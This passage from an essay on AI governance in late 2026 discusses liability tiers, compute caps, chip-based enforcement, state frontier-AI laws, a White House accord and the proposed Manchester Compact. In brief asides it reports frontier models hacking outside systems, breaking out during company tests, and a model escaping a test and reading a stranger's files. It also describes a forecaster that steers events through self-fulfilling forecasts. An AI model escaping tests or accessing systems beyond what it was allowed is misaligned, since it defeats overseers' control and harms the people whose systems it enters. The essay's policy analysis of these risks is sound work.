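3. Developers of systems with all three properties face *strict* liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A developer escapes it by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
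4. Regulators license systems in tiers. At the top, developers have to give numerical guarantees of safety before they build anything.

Aguirre includes the fourth measure because he agrees that liability can't prevent the largest disasters. But nobody can yet give such guarantees for the most capable models, so for now the top tier would in effect ban them.

Aguirre acknowledges difficulties with the definitions. He concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. A developer could claim the exemption for passive systems, and a customer could then add a scaffold that makes the system an agent. Aguirre suggests training models to plan badly or to avoid questions about what to do, but either approach would make a model less useful to a hospital that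 wants a purchasing plan.

A cap on computation is attractive because computation is easier to measure than autonomy. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, a developer could match a 10^27-operation model with about 10^25 operations after five years. Aguirre accepts that a cap wouldn't be useful for long in that case, and presents it as a way to gain time.

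The starting figure may already be out of date. When Aguirre chose it, no model had used that much computation. The Centre for Future Generations imagined the largest models passing it by mid-2026, even in a scenario where progress stalls. If they have passed it, adopting the cap unchanged would mean withdrawing systems that people use.

The usual objection to any ban is that a company can move a forbidden project abroad, and that one developer's restraint protects nobody if others carry on. Aguirre replies that advanced chips come from very few companies. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The chips could contain locks like those in phones and stop working unless someone renewed their licence. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip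 that replies within that time must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

These methods could make an agreement enforceable, but governments would first have to want one. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would each have to conclude that superintelligence would take power from them. A government that expected to control such a system would have a strong reason to cheat.

Aguirre argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. He admits that cures for some diseases would come later and that this is a real drawback, but says almost everyone will still benefit if humanity waits until it can build more powerful systems safely. People who die in the meantime won't benefit, so his case depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much sooner agents would find the cures.

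### Advisers and signatures

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, has described a path to 2035 in which AI is powerful but controllable and has limited agency. Aguirre and others gave input. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents this tool pathway with questions for forecasters about key milestones. The institute offers it for criticism, not as a prediction or an endorsement. It can help lawmakers see what would have to happen for AI to remain a tool, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

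According to a commentary in The Japan Times, the industry can choose to build advisers that make recommendations to people or autonomous agents that decide for them. Lawmakers could make this choice more easily for particular decisions than for whole systems. For example, they can require a doctor to sign every prescription, whatever software prepared it, but it is harder to ensure that the doctor thinks about it. A pharmacist who has to approve 300 orders in an hour has only 12 seconds for each. If a law requires a signature without allowing time for review, it mostly determines who is blamed for mistakes.

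### The law in December 2026

The main measures in the United States and Europe fit the three scenarios unevenly.

| Measure | Status | Main content | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Unplanned agents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, faster incident reports | Unplanned agents |
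| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an annual outside audit | Unplanned and built agents |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | Built agents |
| EU AI Act | Passed in 2024 | Duties that depend on use, including human oversight of high-risk uses | Tools and built agents |
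| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Human control, disclosure, independent checks | All three |

California's law gives the state evidence that only developers have. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that developers must publish a risk assessment for each new frontier model. Every three months they must also tell the state's emergency office about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Reporting on internal use is valuable because the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic began during the companies' own tests.

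The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists loss of control of a frontier model as a ground for reporting if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped a test and read a stranger's files without injuring anyone, that ground wouldn't apply, though another might. According to the California State Senate, developers have 15 days to report, and the law creates no new liability for harm, so victims have to rely on older law.

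New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws otherwise very similar, except that Illinois requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies and far less for the largest. Bad publicity will probably deter them more than the fine.

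None of these state laws would cover the hospital's forecaster, because its supplier is small and its model is far less capable than frontier models. The laws sensibly target the systems that could do the most damage at once, but they leave narrow systems that become agents by accident to ordinary product law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) creates no legal duties, but it comes closest to addressing agents that are built on purpose and then pick up unplanned goals. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Each company will put controls on its models and have an internal team check the controls, an outside auditor assess whether they work, and a board committee oversee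 everyone involved.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. Illinois requires an audit every year, so its audits are more dependable than the one the accord promises. They are also less useful, because they check only compliance. In the same way, an auditor could confirm that a hospital's staff check every order, as its rules say, without finding out whether the checks catch mistakes.

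The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by how people use them. Safin and Balta explain that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses, but that officials designed existing oversight methods around occasional approvals, which are poorly suited to an agent that works continuously across departments. Aguirre credits the Act with reducing some risks, but objects that it exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies, and does nothing to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

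Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a Manchester Compact in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check developers' work. Fourth, AI should serve good purposes and be kept from criminals.

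Nobody can yet show that the most capable systems would meet the first guardrail. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion, which could turn the principle into pass-or-fail tests.

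### The case against strong regulation

The compact also needs support from the United States, but the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a US rejection of global governance in favour of each country's own "AI sovereignty". This year all the G20 members, including China, endorsed the US-backed, non-binding Carolina Principles, which discourage new regulatory agencies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a domestic proposal, not yet law as of July, to create no new regulators and to override the states' AI laws.

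The administration is motivated partly by growth and rivalry. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and increasingly treats American dominance in it as central to his legacy. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

There are better arguments against regulation than the claim that companies can police themselves. Lawmakers don't know which scenario they are in, and a detailed rule can outlast the technology it describes. Aguirre notes that the EU AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to effect. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 3,000-fold in that time. Rules also burden small companies more. A $2 million audit costs a company with $500 million in revenue 0.4% of that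 revenue, but it costs a company with $20 million in revenue 10%.

These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical rules and to exempt small developers from some duties, but weaker reasons to have no binding rules, because at the same pace lawmakers who wait for certainty will always be late. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a middle course, in which the state collects evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. Complaints about conflicting state laws are also weaker now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to act as a national standard.

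Self-regulation has a poor recent record. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, so its signatories left room for binding rules.

### When a rule fits the wrong scenario

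A measure that is sensible in one scenario can cause harm in another. Suppose lawmakers assume that forecasters are tools and make their suppliers pay whenever a forecast misses by more than 10%. A supplier will then keep whichever version misses least in live use, and the one that forecasts 200 vials never misses. The rule would therefore encourage the kind of selection that produces agents by accident. It would be better to make suppliers pay when pharmacists can't fill prescriptions. That rule would still reward a forecaster for steering events, but it would reward steering that keeps pharmacies stocked.

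Exemptions for tools can fail in a similar way. If agents need a licence and forecasting tools don't, a supplier can remove the feature that places a hospital's orders, sell the rest as a forecasting tool and leave a pharmacist to enter the numbers by hand. The hospital would order much as before, but no regulator would oversee the system.

The measures that best protect people against rogue agents may be the riskiest if AI stays a tool. Aguirre endorses another group's plan to put all frontier development under a single international body, although he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. One careful developer is much safer than twenty if the main danger is a misaligned agent. But if people who want to rule without consent captured that body, they would have the only advanced AI in the world.

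Governments have begun to test policies against several possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios from two questions, whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor dominates. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, serves a similar purpose and warns that the future may mix elements of all its scenarios. An official could ask what each proposed rule would do if the AI system it covers turned out to be a tool, an unplanned agent or one built deliberately.

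Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help in all three scenarios, because misuse, hidden goals and disobedient agents all leave evidence that someone inside a company may see first. A public record of which AI systems essential services rely on, and what those systems can do, would also help in all three. It would show, for example, how many hospitals use the same forecasting system and which products have recently gained access to bank accounts.

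The law could also require hospitals to order their drugs without AI for one month a year. Pharmacists would stay in practice, so they could recognise a bad forecast or manage without the tool. The month would also show whether the forecasts had been self-fulfilling, and whether the hospital could switch off a purchasing agent while engineers investigated. If the month cost £10,000 in extra work but exposed an unnoticed loss of £2,000 a week, the hospital would recover the cost within five weeks of stopping the loss.
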